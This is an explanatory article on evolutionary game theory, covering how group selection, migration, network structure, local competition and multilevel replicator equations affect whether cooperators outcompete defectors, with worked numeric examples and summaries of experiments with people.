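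Dividing the combined payoffs by m + n gives cooperators b − c against cooperators and br − c against defectors, where r = m/(m + n). Defectors get b(1 − r) and 0, respectively. These are the payoffs in Grafen's version of kin selection. Ten groups of ten correspond to r = 1/2, the relatedness of full siblings, and Hamilton's rule then requires b/c > 2, as the group-splitting rule does. r approaches 1 when there are many small groups and 0 when there are a few large ones. Other theorists have used kin selection methods to rederive the rule for the donation game.

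The combined game describes large populations and can mislead in small ones. If b is 2.1, c is 1 and there are ten groups of ten, cooperators are dominant in the combined game. But in the two-stage calculation, their gains are 9.9 and their losses are 11.1, so selection opposes them.

### Migration, more levels and frequent division

Traulsen and Nowak extended the model to migration by letting each offspring move to a random group with probability λ. A full group divides about once in 1/s births, so z = λ/s is the average number of migrants it sends out in its lifetime. On average, it also receives that many. The condition for cooperation becomes

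b/c > 1 + z + n/m

Migrating defectors take over groups more easily than migrating cooperators do, so migration reduces the cooperators' gain at each stage of competition between groups from b − c to about b − c − zc.

With n = m = 10, b = 3 and c = 1, z must be below 1. If s is 0.001, a group lasts about 1,000 births, or 100 generations of its ten members, so it must receive less than one migrant per 100 generations. The relatedness formula of Schonmann and colleagues allowed up to one migrant per generation at the same b and c. The limit is so much lower here because it depends on how common migration is relative to division, and groups that rarely divide rarely compete while migrants keep arriving.

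The model also extends to more than two levels of selection. For example, groups might belong to clusters that also divide, but even more rarely than groups do. If there are M clusters of m groups each, a cooperator's descendants have to take over a group, then a cluster, then the population. The third takeover adds about M stages at which cooperators gain b − c, so for large populations the condition becomes roughly b/c > 1 + n/(m + M). With groups of ten, b/c must exceed about 2 for one cluster of ten groups and about 1.5 for ten such clusters. If all hundred groups compete directly, it only has to exceed about 1.1, because cooperators then gain at about a hundred stages instead of twenty.

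All these formulas assume that division is rare. In simulations, Traulsen and colleagues found that more frequent division favours cooperators, for two reasons. First, groups are smaller on average, because some have not grown back to full size, and cooperators lose less in taking over a smaller group. With b = 3 and c = 1, the losses add up to 12 in a group of ten and 7 in a group of five. Second, mixed groups also divide, which can produce a group of only cooperators even if they have not outcompeted every defector in the old group. When division is frequent, cooperators can therefore need a lower b/c than the rule requires.

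### Stronger selection

The 2006 derivation also assumes weak selection. Under stronger selection, the linear fitness rule can give negative values. For example, a lone cooperator with a payoff of −1 has a fitness of 1 − 2ω, which is negative if ω is above 1/2. The 2008 paper instead uses e^(ω × payoff), which is always positive, so ω can take any positive value. For small ω, the results are the same as with the linear rule.

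With this change, the chance that a single cooperator takes over, divided by the chance that a single defector does, is exactly e raised to the power of ω[(m − 2)(b − c) − nc]. This is above 1 if b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), so the same inequality decides which type takes over more easily, however strong selection is. For ten groups of ten with b = 3 and c = 1, the bracket is 16 − 10 = 6, and the chances are:

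| Intensity of selection (ω) | One cooperator takes over | One defector takes over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 170 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,310 | 1 in 26,300 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 103 million | 403 |

Stronger selection makes takeovers by either type rarer, because a cooperator hardly ever takes over a group of defectors and an all-defector group hardly ever replaces all-cooperator groups. Comparing a mutant's chance of taking over the population with a neutral mutant's is then no longer useful. At ω = 0.5, a cooperator's chance is far below the neutral 1 in 100, but it is still 20 times a defector's. In the long run the population would consist of cooperators about 95% of the time, although it might go through many mutations before changing from one state to the other.

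The 2008 result also covers games other than the donation game. Cooperators take over more easily than defectors if

2(m − 2)(R − P) + n(R + S − T − P) > 0

where R, S, T and P are the payoffs of the general Prisoner's Dilemma. The first term dominates if there are many more groups than members per group, and only the payoffs in uniform groups matter. The second dominates if there are few, large groups, and the outcome is the same as in one well-mixed population.

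The inequality also holds when both strategies are stable. Suppose two A players earn 4 each, two B players earn 2 each, and in a mixed pair A earns 0 and B earns 3. In a large well-mixed population, B has the advantage because it earns more when each strategy makes up half the population. With ten groups, A takes over more easily than B if the groups have fewer than 32 members. Competition among groups can therefore lead a population to the better of two stable outcomes, as well as support a costly behaviour.

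### Where the rule does not apply

With only two groups, no benefit is large enough for selection to favor cooperation if groups rarely divide. An all-cooperator group has a single stage of competition in which to gain b − c, and by then its founder's lineage has already incurred losses of b + c(n − 1), which are always larger. A bigger benefit does not help, because it also raises what the defectors in a mixed group receive.

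With some payoffs, a single cooperator and a single defector can both have a better-than-neutral chance of taking over. This cannot happen in the donation game under weak selection, where a cooperator's chance is above neutral exactly when a defector's is below it. It does happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With eight groups of up to eight members, the formulas of Traulsen and colleagues give a single cooperator and a single defector the same chance, (1/64)(1 + ω/2). This is above the neutral value of 1/64, and neither type is favoured over the other. In large populations with these payoffs, both chances are above neutral whenever n is between 1.2 and 1.5 times m.

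With these payoffs, competition between groups can leave each type better off when it is rare, which helps single mutants of both types. The combined game does not show the tie at m = n = 8. In that game, a cooperator gets 48 against a cooperator and 24 against a defector, while a defector gets 48 and 16, so cooperators never do worse than defectors.

If each type does better when rare, the two may coexist for a long time. Traulsen and colleagues leave such games out of their discussion because the time until one type disappears can be extremely long. The rule b/c > 1 + n/m concerns only the probability that a single mutant's type takes over, so it does not give the share of cooperators while both types remain, or how long cooperators would last.

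### Other ways for groups to compete

Groups die at random in Traulsen and Nowak's model, but in a war or a famine the less cooperative ones may be more likely to die. Böttcher and Nagler (2016), in *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction*, kept the rest of the model and made each group's chance of dying inversely proportional to the average fitness of its members. An all-cooperator group now has an advantage both in dividing and in surviving the divisions of others. Its gain at each stage doubles, and the condition without migration becomes

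b/c > 1 + n/(2m − 3)

With ten groups of ten, cooperation then requires b/c above 1.59 instead of 2.25. With three groups, the threshold is 4.33 instead of 11, and even two groups can support cooperation if b/c is above 11. The difference shrinks as the number of groups grows, because when a lone all-cooperator group divides among many all-defector groups, the group that dies is almost certain to be an all-defector group anyway.

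With migration and large n and m, the condition is b/c > 1 + (n/m + z)/2. At b = 3, c = 1 and n = m, it allows a group up to three migrants in its lifetime instead of one. Böttcher and Nagler's simulations, with s = 0.001 and ω = 0.1, agreed closely with their formulas. They report a 50 to 80% reduction in the required ratio, depending on the circumstances. The reduction is only 29% for ten groups of ten, and larger reductions require few groups, large groups or more migration.

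The order of events also matters. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, a group's division causes another group to die, whereas in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, a group's death makes room for another to divide. If deaths are rare in the second model, every group has reached the size at which it can divide before a place opens up. Growing faster then gives a group no advantage, so cooperators can benefit only if their groups die less often.

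Traulsen and Nowak also used one intensity of selection for both levels, since a group divides more often only because its members reproduce more. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) gives individuals and groups separate intensities and studies the ratio between them, W. With the exponential fitness rule, cooperators take over more easily than defectors if

W(m − 1)(b − c) > b + c(n − 1)

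With ten groups of ten, W must be above 2/3. At b = 2, selection between groups would have to be at least 1.22 times as strong as selection within them. The original model has W = 1, so its threshold depends on the assumption that payoffs matter equally in both kinds of competition.

Cooperators lose their advantage if groups play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The rule assumes that, in competition between groups, an all-cooperator group earns b − c and an all-defector group earns 0, whichever group it competes with. Ispolatov and colleagues instead consider groups that can exploit each other, so that a less cooperative group earns more against any opponent. If any two groups are equally likely to meet, cooperation then fails even without selection inside groups. Adding the within-group and between-group payoff matrices gives the same result, because n donation games within groups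 and m between them amount to n + m donation games, in which defectors always win.

Even when cooperative groups grow faster, the rule also depends on the assumption that a new group can replace any other in the population. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020) found in *The cancellation effect at the group level* that cooperation needs a higher b/c if groups compete mainly with their neighbours.

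## Clusters of cooperators on networks and among neighbouring groups

Competition between neighbours can help or harm cooperators, depending on who competes with whom for each vacant place. The reason is clearest for single individuals on a ring, and much of it also applies to a ring of groups.

### How a cluster holds its border

On a ring everyone has two neighbours, so a cooperator loses 2c in total and gives b to each neighbour. A random individual dies at each step and its neighbours compete to fill the place, as in the network model behind b/c > k. The descendants of one cooperator therefore form a single unbroken cluster, which grows or shrinks only at its two borders.

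Suppose the cluster and the stretch of defectors next to it both have several members. The border between them can move only when one of the two individuals beside it dies.

| Who dies | Payoff of the competing cooperator | Payoff of the competing defector | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defector at the border | b − 2c | 0 | 1 against 0 |
| The cooperator at the border | 2b − 2c | b | 4 against 3 |

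When the border defector dies, the cooperator at the edge of the cluster, who has one cooperating neighbour, competes with a defector who has none. When the border cooperator dies, a cooperator from inside the cluster, who has two cooperating neighbours, competes with the border defector, who has one. The cooperator's payoff is higher by b − 2c in both cases, so cooperators are favoured exactly when b/c > 2, which is the rule b/c > k with k = 2.

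The advantage is small under weak selection. With b = 3, c = 1 and ω = 0.1, a cooperator replaces a defector that dies at the border 52.4% of the time, and a defector replaces a cooperator that dies there 48.1% of the time.

A new cluster also starts from a lone cooperator, which earns −2c, and this initial loss matters more on a small ring. *Evolutionary games on cycles* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) gives the exact condition under weak selection as b/c > 2 + 4/(N − 4) for a ring of N individuals. The threshold is 2.67 with ten individuals and 2.04 with a hundred.

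With more than two neighbours, clusters break into many pieces, and counting borders no longer works. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) used pair approximation. They compared a cooperator and a defector competing for the place of an individual that had just died. That individual had treated both alike, so they left it out and counted each competitor's k − 1 other neighbours. On average, the cooperator has exactly one more cooperator among these than the defector has. That extra neighbour is worth b, and helping all k neighbours costs ck, so the cooperator does better if b/c > k. Both rows of the table for the ring show the one extra cooperator.

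Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule b/c > k with a million simulated runs per setting, on five kinds of network with two to ten neighbours per individual. The simulations suggest that this condition is necessary but not quite sufficient. The gap between k and the b/c ratio needed to favour cooperation was largest on irregular networks with many neighbours, and it was smaller in populations of 500 than in populations of 100.

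### When birth comes before death

If the order is reversed, an individual first reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The border moves only when one of the two individuals beside it reproduces across it. The cooperator there earns b − 2c and the defector earns b, so the defector is ahead by 2c however large b is. Cooperators inside the cluster may earn more than anyone else, but their offspring replace only other cooperators.

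With birth-first updating, individuals compete directly with the neighbours they help, so their help strengthens their rivals. With death-first updating, the rivals for an empty place are two steps apart on the network, so most of a cooperator's help goes to individuals it isn't competing with. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that birth-first updating never favours cooperation on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, whatever the starting arrangement.

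The order matters only because it usually determines where fitness has its effect. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four processes on networks where everyone's ties add up to the same total strength:

| First step, anywhere in the population | Second step, among neighbours | Can selection favour cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| a random individual dies | a fitter neighbour is likelier to reproduce | yes |
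| a random individual reproduces | a less fit neighbour is likelier to die | yes |
| a fitter individual is likelier to reproduce | a random neighbour dies | no |
| a less fit individual is likelier to die | a random neighbour reproduces | no |

Two of the four processes can favour cooperation, and both do so under the same condition. For the other two, the condition is the same as in a well-mixed population, and cooperation never meets it.

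Under imitation, a randomly chosen individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Cooperation then requires b/c > k + 2, which means b/c > 4 on a large ring. The threshold is higher because a border defector earns more than a border cooperator and so is less likely to switch strategy.

Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, find this sensitivity troubling because natural populations do not strictly alternate between births and deaths, and they propose mixing the two processes. On a large ring, if death comes first in a fraction δ of the steps, the border calculation gives the condition b/c > 2/δ. Cooperation is therefore impossible only if birth always comes first, but b/c must be above 20 if death comes first in a tenth of the steps.

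### A formula for any network

The rule b/c > k gives every neighbour equal weight, but in real networks some ties are stronger than others, and some individuals have many more ties. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) derived an exact threshold for b/c on any network under weak selection, when an individual dies first and its neighbours then compete to fill the vacancy.

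Their method traces ancestry backwards. An individual's parent was one of its neighbours, its grandparent was a neighbour of that neighbour, and so on, so each line of ancestors is a random walk on the network. The longer two such walks take to meet, the longer the two individuals are expected to have different strategies. Let t₁ be the average meeting time for two neighbours, and t₂ and t₃ the average meeting times for the two ends of random walks of two and three steps. Selection favours cooperation if t₃ is larger than t₁ and

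b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

A cooperator's rivals are two steps away. The cooperator bears the cost more often than a rival, by an amount proportional to t₂. But the cooperator's neighbours are one step away from it, while the rival's neighbours are three steps away, so the cooperator's neighbours are more likely to be cooperators. This advantage is proportional to t₃ − t₁. On a ring of ten, t₁ is 9, t₂ is 8 and t₃ is 12, so b/c must be above 8/3, or 2.67, which agrees with Ohtsuki and Nowak.

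Cooperation does best where individuals form strongly tied pairs. In a large population where everyone has five equally strong ties, b/c must be above 5 for cooperation to be favoured. If one of each individual's five ties is ten times as strong as each of the others, so that the pair interact and replace each other ten times as often, the threshold falls to about 1.9. With b = 3 and c = 1, the strongest tie has to be about 4.5 times as strong as each of the others.

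Some networks cannot support cooperation. In a star, one individual at the hub is connected to everyone else. When the hub dies, the others compete for its place. All of them have received the same help from the hub, so those who cooperated are worse off by c. When any other individual dies, only the hub can replace it, so there is no competition. Joining two large stars at their hubs makes cooperation possible if b/c > 5/2, because the hub of a cooperative star receives help from its own neighbours and can then compete for the other hub's place.

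Allen and colleagues also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. In 71% of them, a high enough b/c allowed cooperation, and the threshold was always higher than the average number of neighbours. Thresholds varied widely among networks with the same average. The formula remained accurate in simulations with a fitness cost of 2.5%.

The threshold is where selection begins to help cooperators, but it does not measure how much selection helps them beyond that point, so a network with a lower threshold is not necessarily better for cooperation in every respect. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) cautions that the threshold is only part of the comparison. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the method to populations in which the game itself can change.

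### Tests with people

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested b/c > k by placing people on rings. Each participant was connected to one, two or three people on each side, so k was 2, 4 or 6. In every round, participants either paid 10 points per neighbour to give all their neighbours b points each, or gave nothing to any of them. Afterwards they saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

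The first experiment had 109 participants at Yale, who played 50 rounds with b/c = 6 and k = 2. In some sessions everyone kept the same place on the ring, and in others the computer shuffled the places before every round. Cooperation stayed high when the places were fixed and declined when they were shuffled.

In the second experiment, 1,163 people played 15 rounds online. It tested every combination of k and b/c at values of 2, 4 and 6, with four sessions of about 24 people for each. In the three combinations with b/c above k, cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game. In the other six it kept falling, and having b/c equal to k was no better than having it below k. Shuffling participants' places in the network made cooperation decline even when b/c was above k.

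Clusters formed as the theory predicts. When b/c was above k, cooperators had a clearly larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more. At lower ratios, cooperators did not cluster in this way and defectors earned more.

The participants also changed strategy for no apparent reason, which theorists treat as mutation. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c was above k, and 14.1% of the time otherwise. Mutation breaks up clusters and raises the threshold. In theory, at a mutation rate of 5.1%, b/c must be above 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. All three successful combinations meet these stricter conditions.

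The experiment supports the rule but does not show that people behave like the individuals in the model. Participants met the same neighbours repeatedly, so they could also reciprocate, and a high b/c makes reciprocity easier. Rand and colleagues found that the difference in final cooperation remained after controlling for b/c but was only just significant (P = 0.047). They also tested only ring networks.

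Many earlier experiments had found no benefit from fixed networks. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to low ratios of benefit to cost (b/c). One experiment used b/c = 3 with four neighbours, and another used b/c = 2 with an average of 3.25. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) had people play on a grid with eight neighbours each, in a game whose equivalent of b/c was 5.67. Two other experiments met the condition and still found no stable cooperation, but one ran each network only once and the other did not tell participants how the payoffs worked.

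Low ratios may not be the whole explanation. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analyzed the decisions of 400 people, in 15 groups with fixed places on a grid and 10 groups with changing places, and concluded that the way people revise their strategies does not promote cooperation on networks. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), participants could move around a grid. Clusters of cooperators formed, but they dissolved within a few rounds because the cooperators at the borders would not go on being cheated.

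In the model, a border cooperator holds its place by reproducing successfully, even though the defector next to it earns more. A person in the same position may stop cooperating. Many people cooperate only if enough others do, whatever the payoffs, and the review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists this kind of response among the possible reasons for the mismatch. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation started at an average of 69.5% across all conditions. By the fifteenth and last round, it had fallen to 42.8% on fixed networks and to 57.0% in groups that received random recommendations about changing their connections.

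### Small clusters of reciprocators

A cooperator who stops helping defectors loses less at the border of a cluster, so a cluster of reciprocators can survive with far less contact among its members than cooperators who help everyone would need. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton made this argument in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). A small cluster of tit-for-tat players can invade a population of defectors if its members meet each other often enough.

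With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players who meet earn 20 each, and a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector loses 1. The defectors almost always meet each other and earn 0. If a fraction p of each tit-for-tat player's meetings are with others in the cluster, that player earns 20p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive if p is above 1/21.

In general, p must be above c(1 − w)/(b − cw). Longer relationships lower this fraction quickly:

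| Chance of another round (w) | Average number of rounds | Share of meetings that must be within the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 201 |

With a single round, the condition is p > c/b, which is Hamilton's rule with p as relatedness. In a well-mixed population with w = 0.9, tit-for-tat players must make up about 5.6% of the population to do better than defectors. A cluster of them can do better even if it is a tiny part of the population, as long as at least one in 21 of its members' meetings is with another member.

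In his 1984 book of the same name, Axelrod asked whether defectors could use clusters in the same way. They cannot if the population plays a strategy that never defects first and that a single defector cannot invade. With the payoffs above, tit-for-tat players earn 20 from each other. A defector earns 3 from a tit-for-tat player and 0 from another defector, so clustering makes defectors do even worse. The same holds for any other invading strategy, because its members earn no more from the residents than the residents earn from each other, and no two players can average more than b − c per round between them.

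Clustering therefore helps cooperation start but does not help defection return. Cooperation may still not last, because the population can drift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation.

### Groups that compete with their neighbours

Clustering has a drawback when the members of a cluster also compete with each other. Biologists call this the cancellation effect, because the competition cancels the benefit of the cooperators' help. It prevents cooperation from succeeding on a ring when birth comes before death. Akdeniz and van Veelen showed that it also occurs among groups.

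In their model, m groups of n members form a ring. At each step, one of three events happens:

- In a random group, one member reproduces and its offspring replaces a member of the same group. Cooperators have a lower chance of reproducing, by an amount proportional to c.
- A group produces an identical copy of itself, which replaces another group. A group's chance of doing so rises with b times its share of cooperators.
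- Two individuals from neighbouring groups change places.

They compared two versions. In the global version the copy can replace any group, and the groups in between move along to make room. In the local version it replaces one of the parent group's two neighbours. Let u and v be the chances that a step is an individual birth or a group birth, rₛ the relatedness between members of the same group, and r₁ the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. Under weak selection, cooperation needs:

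Global competition: b/c > (u/v) × [(n − 1)/n] × (1 − rₛ)/[1 + (n − 1)rₛ]

Local competition: b/c > (u/v) × [(n − 1)/n] × [m/(m − 1)] × (1 − rₛ)/[1 + (n − 1)rₛ − nr₁]

Since b affects the reproduction of groups and c that of individuals, these thresholds are not directly comparable with 1 + n/m.

The formulas differ in three ways. The factor m/(m − 1) slightly raises the local threshold but hardly matters when there are many groups. Relatedness within groups is higher under local competition, which lowers the threshold. The term −nr₁ raises the threshold again, because a cooperative group's neighbours tend to be cooperative too, so the group gains little by replacing one of them.

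Suppose there are 50 groups of ten, and rₛ is 0.2 under global competition and 0.25 under local competition. The local threshold would be about 18% lower than the global one if neighbouring groups were unrelated, but it is 19% higher when r₁ = 0.1. Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the local threshold is always higher if there are more than three groups. With two or three groups, local and global competition are identical because every group is a neighbour of every other.

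The gap can be large at intermediate migration rates, but it disappears at both extremes. If migration is extremely common, individuals are no more closely related to their groupmates or neighbours than to anyone else. If it is extremely rare, almost every group is all cooperators or all defectors. Only the borders between the two types then matter, and there an all-cooperator group always reproduces faster than its all-defector neighbour. Local competition in this case slows the spread of cooperation without changing its chance of success.

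Researchers working with field data often measure the share of genetic variation that lies between groups and use it to calculate how large the benefit to the group must be. That calculation assumes global competition, so it makes group selection look easier than it is when groups compete mainly with their neighbours. A correct estimate would also require knowing how local the competition is, which Akdeniz and van Veelen expect to be hard to determine.

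### Groups that help or exploit their neighbours

In the 2026 model of Ispolatov and colleagues, groups play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Cooperation fails if every group is equally likely to meet every other, but it can survive if groups compete with their neighbours.

The simulations had 1,000 groups on a ring. A group's level of cooperation is the average of its members' levels, which range from 0 to 1. Its payoff is b times the average level of its two neighbours, minus c times its own level, with b = 2.5 and c = 1. If every group were either all cooperators or all defectors, the payoffs around a border would be:

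| Group | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperators, inside the cluster | 1.50 |
| Cooperators, at the border | 0.25 |
| Defectors, at the border | 1.25 |
| Defectors, away from the border | 0.00 |

Suppose that a random group dies and its more successful neighbour splits to fill the place. If the defector group at the border dies, its cooperator neighbour has a payoff of 0.25 and its defector neighbour has 0, so cooperators fill the place. If the cooperator group at the border dies, cooperators fill the place again, with a payoff of 1.50 against 1.25. The border moves in the cooperators' favour because b/c is above 2, as it does for individuals.

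Cooperators also gain if a group splits first and then replaces the less successful of its two neighbours. A border group of cooperators then replaces the neighbouring defectors, whose payoff is 1.25, rather than the cooperators on its other side, whose payoff is 1.50. A border group of defectors replaces other defectors, whose payoff is 0, so the border does not move. But if the more successful groups split and replace a neighbour at random, the border defectors split more often than the border cooperators and the cluster shrinks. In the simulations, cooperation then disappeared even with no selection within groups.

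Groups in the model are mixed, and defectors increase within every group, so cooperation never became complete. It persisted across a range of strengths of within-group selection, provided that payoffs affected the choice between neighbouring groups. It mattered less whether payoffs also affected the first choice, which was made among all groups. When death came first, cooperation was highest if the dying group was chosen at random. On a square grid of 2,500 groups with four neighbours each and b = 4.5, the average level of cooperation was 0.59, and it fell to 0.51 when selection within groups was twice as strong.

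The models of Akdeniz and van Veelen and of Ispolatov and colleagues lead to opposite conclusions about local competition, mainly because they make different assumptions about how a cooperative group affects its neighbours. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's model, cooperation makes a group reproduce faster wherever it is but does not help its neighbours, so cooperative neighbours are only stronger competitors. In the model of Ispolatov and colleagues, a cooperative group helps the groups next to it at some loss to itself, and it does well only if they help in return, so it benefits from spatial structure that brings such groups together.

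The models also differ in how groups replace each other. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's local version, successful groups anywhere on the ring can reproduce, and each replaces a random neighbour. The same process eliminates cooperation in the 2026 model. Ispolatov and colleagues get cooperation when neighbours' payoffs determine which of them survives or reproduces, and in their simulations the more successful neighbour always wins. Selection is much stronger there than in Akdeniz and van Veelen's formulas, which assume weak selection, so the size of the effect in one model is weak evidence of its size in the other.

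## When competing groups settle into a lasting mix with cooperators

In simulations by Ispolatov and colleagues, neither cooperators nor defectors take over, and the average level of cooperation settles at an intermediate value. The rule b/c > 1 + n/m does not describe this state because it concerns only a single mutant's chance of taking over. With very many groups, a takeover can take so long that the mix in the meantime matters more than the takeover.

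*A dynamical model of two-level selection* (Simon, 2010) follows the whole mix over time as individuals are born and die and groups split and go extinct, at rates that can depend on the state of the entire population. In the long run, the population often contained a complicated mixture of groups that differed in size, age and level of cooperation. Simon and Nielsen (2012), in *Numerical solutions and animations of group selection dynamics*, solved and animated such models and concluded that group selection is a potent force under a variety of conditions. Their numerical solutions do not give a general threshold, but a simpler model that Shishi Luo proposed in 2014 gives one.

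### One equation for all the groups

Luo's model has a fixed number of groups of fixed size. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators by a fixed amount, and each offspring replaces a random member of its own group. Groups also copy themselves at a rate that rises in proportion to their share of cooperators. Each copy is exact and replaces a random group.

Luo and Mattingly (2017), in *Scaling limits of a model for selection at two scales*, proved that if the number and size of groups both grow without limit, chance averages out and a single equation describes the population. Let y be the share of cooperators in a group, and let f be the density of groups at each value of y. The area under f between 0.8 and 0.9, for example, is the proportion of groups in which 80% to 90% of members cooperate. As before, x is the cooperators' share of the whole population, which here is the average of y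 over all groups. The equation is

∂f/∂t = ∂/∂y[y(1 − y)f] + L(y − x)f

The left side is the change in density over time. The first term on the right is within-group selection, which moves every mixed group towards y = 0 at speed y(1 − y). Groups move fastest when they are half cooperators and slowest when they are nearly all cooperators or nearly all defectors. This term raises the density at a given y if more groups arrive from higher values of y than leave for lower ones. The second term is between-group competition, which makes groups with more cooperators than average more common and groups with fewer than average rarer.

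L measures the strength of selection between groups relative to selection within them. It is the difference in copying rate between an all-cooperator and an all-defector group, divided by the difference in reproduction rate between a defector and a cooperator. Luo and Mattingly write L as λ, which is unrelated to migration here. In one unit of time, the ratio of defectors to cooperators in a mixed group grows by a factor of about 2.7, so a group that is 99% cooperators falls to 50% in 4.6 units.

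Within-group selection and between-group competition can balance exactly. When L is 2 and the groups are spread evenly from 0% to 100% cooperators, f is 1 everywhere and x is 1/2. The first term is then 1 − 2y and the second is 2y − 1, so they add up to zero for every y. At y = 0.8, for example, within-group selection lowers the density at a rate of 0.6 and between-group competition raises it at the same rate. Every mixed group still loses cooperators, but more cooperative groups are copied often enough to keep the overall distribution unchanged.

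### The threshold

The outcome depends on L and on how many groups start out with almost no defectors. Suppose that, for small d, the proportion of groups starting with a share of defectors below d is about C × d^θ, where C is a constant. If the groups are spread evenly, θ is 1, and one group in 100 starts with less than 1% defectors. If the starting density is 2(1 − y), which falls to zero at full cooperation, θ is 2 and only one group in 10,000 does. A larger θ therefore means fewer nearly all-cooperator groups. Luo and Mattingly proved these results:

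| Groups at the start | Long-run state |
|---|---|
| Some fraction of them have no defectors at all | all groups are all cooperators |
| None is all cooperators, but some come as close as one likes, and L > θ | a lasting mix |
| The same, but L ≤ θ | all groups are all defectors |
| None is above some share of cooperators short of 100% | all groups are all defectors, whatever L is |

In the lasting mix, the density is proportional to y^(L − θ − 1) × (1 − y)^(θ − 1), and the cooperators' share of the population is 1 − θ/L. For the two starting distributions above, this gives:

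| L | Cooperators in the long run, even start (θ = 1) | Cooperators in the long run, start with few cooperative groups (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Just above the threshold, most groups contain few cooperators. With θ = 2 and L = 3, a third of all individuals cooperate, but the density is highest at y = 0.

Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, put payoffs into the model by letting individuals reproduce according to their own payoff and groups according to their members' average payoff. Let K be the rate at which groups copy themselves relative to the rate at which individuals reproduce, multiplied by the intensity of selection between groups relative to that within them. In the donation game, L is then K(b − c)/c, and cooperators last if

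b/c > 1 + θ/K

This condition resembles b/c > 1 + n/m, but it doesn't include the size or number of groups because both are infinite. With b = 3, c = 1 and an even start, K must be above 1/2. If payoffs count equally at both levels, a group must reproduce more than half as often as an average member.

This condition is hard to meet because individuals normally reproduce much faster than groups. The group-splitting model can favour cooperators even when groups hardly ever divide, because its small groups become all cooperators or all defectors before they split. An infinitely large mixed group never becomes all cooperators, so competition between groups has to keep pace with the loss of cooperators within it.

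### Why the most cooperative groups decide the outcome

After time t, the only groups that still have a majority of cooperators are those that started with a share of defectors below about e^(−t). By the definition of θ, they make up about C × e^(−θt) of the starting groups. Each of them has left about e^(Lt) copies for every copy left by an all-defector group. The product of these two quantities grows at a rate of L − θ, so if L is larger than θ, mostly cooperative groups multiply faster than defectors take them over.

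A group with no defectors never declines in this model. Even if only one group in a million starts this way and L is small, its copies eventually replace all other groups. If instead every group starts with at least some fixed, nonzero share of defectors, the supply of highly cooperative groups eventually runs out.

Cooperators can still become common for a while. Suppose that one group in a million starts with 99.9% cooperators, all the others contain only defectors, and L is 4. The cooperators' share of the population rises from almost nothing to 13% after 3 units of time and to about 90% after 4.5. By then the cooperative groups have replaced nearly all the others, but defectors are multiplying inside them, and the cooperators' share falls to 4% after 10 units. Luo and Mattingly point out that an arbitrarily small disturbance of an all-defector population can cause such a rise, even though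 the population always returns to defection. A high level of cooperation at one moment is therefore weak evidence that it will last.

### Games in which a mixed group does best

Cooney and Mori (2021), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, proved a more general threshold, which covers every Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs T > R > P > S, cooperators last if

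K > θ(T − R)/(R − P)

T − R is what a player gains by defecting in a group of cooperators, and R − P is how much higher the average payoff is in an all-cooperator group than in an all-defector group. The payoff S does not matter, because the outcome depends on groups in which hardly anyone meets a defector. K must be above θ when T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and above θ/2 when they are 5, 4, 2 and 0.

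Above the threshold, the average payoff in the population is R − θ(T − R)/K. It approaches R as competition between groups gets stronger, but never exceeds it. This limit matters in games where a mixed group earns more than an all-cooperator group. With T = 4.5, R = 2.5, P = 2 and S = 1, the average payoffs are:

| Share of cooperators in the group | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 2.50 |
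| 75% | 2.56 |
| 100% | 2.50 |

As K, the strength of competition between groups, grows without limit, nearly all groups end up close to 50% cooperators, even though groups with 75% do best. Cooney calls this effect the "shadow of lower-level selection".

The cause is again the supply of nearly all-cooperator groups, from which all later groups descend. These groups earn about 2.5. If the population's average payoff rose above 2.5, they would copy themselves less often than average and become rarer, and nothing would replace the groups that lose their cooperators. This keeps the average near 2.5. As a group loses cooperators, it earns more than 2.5 until cooperators fall to 50%, and less after that. Groups multiply above 50% and become rarer below it, so they are most common around 50%.

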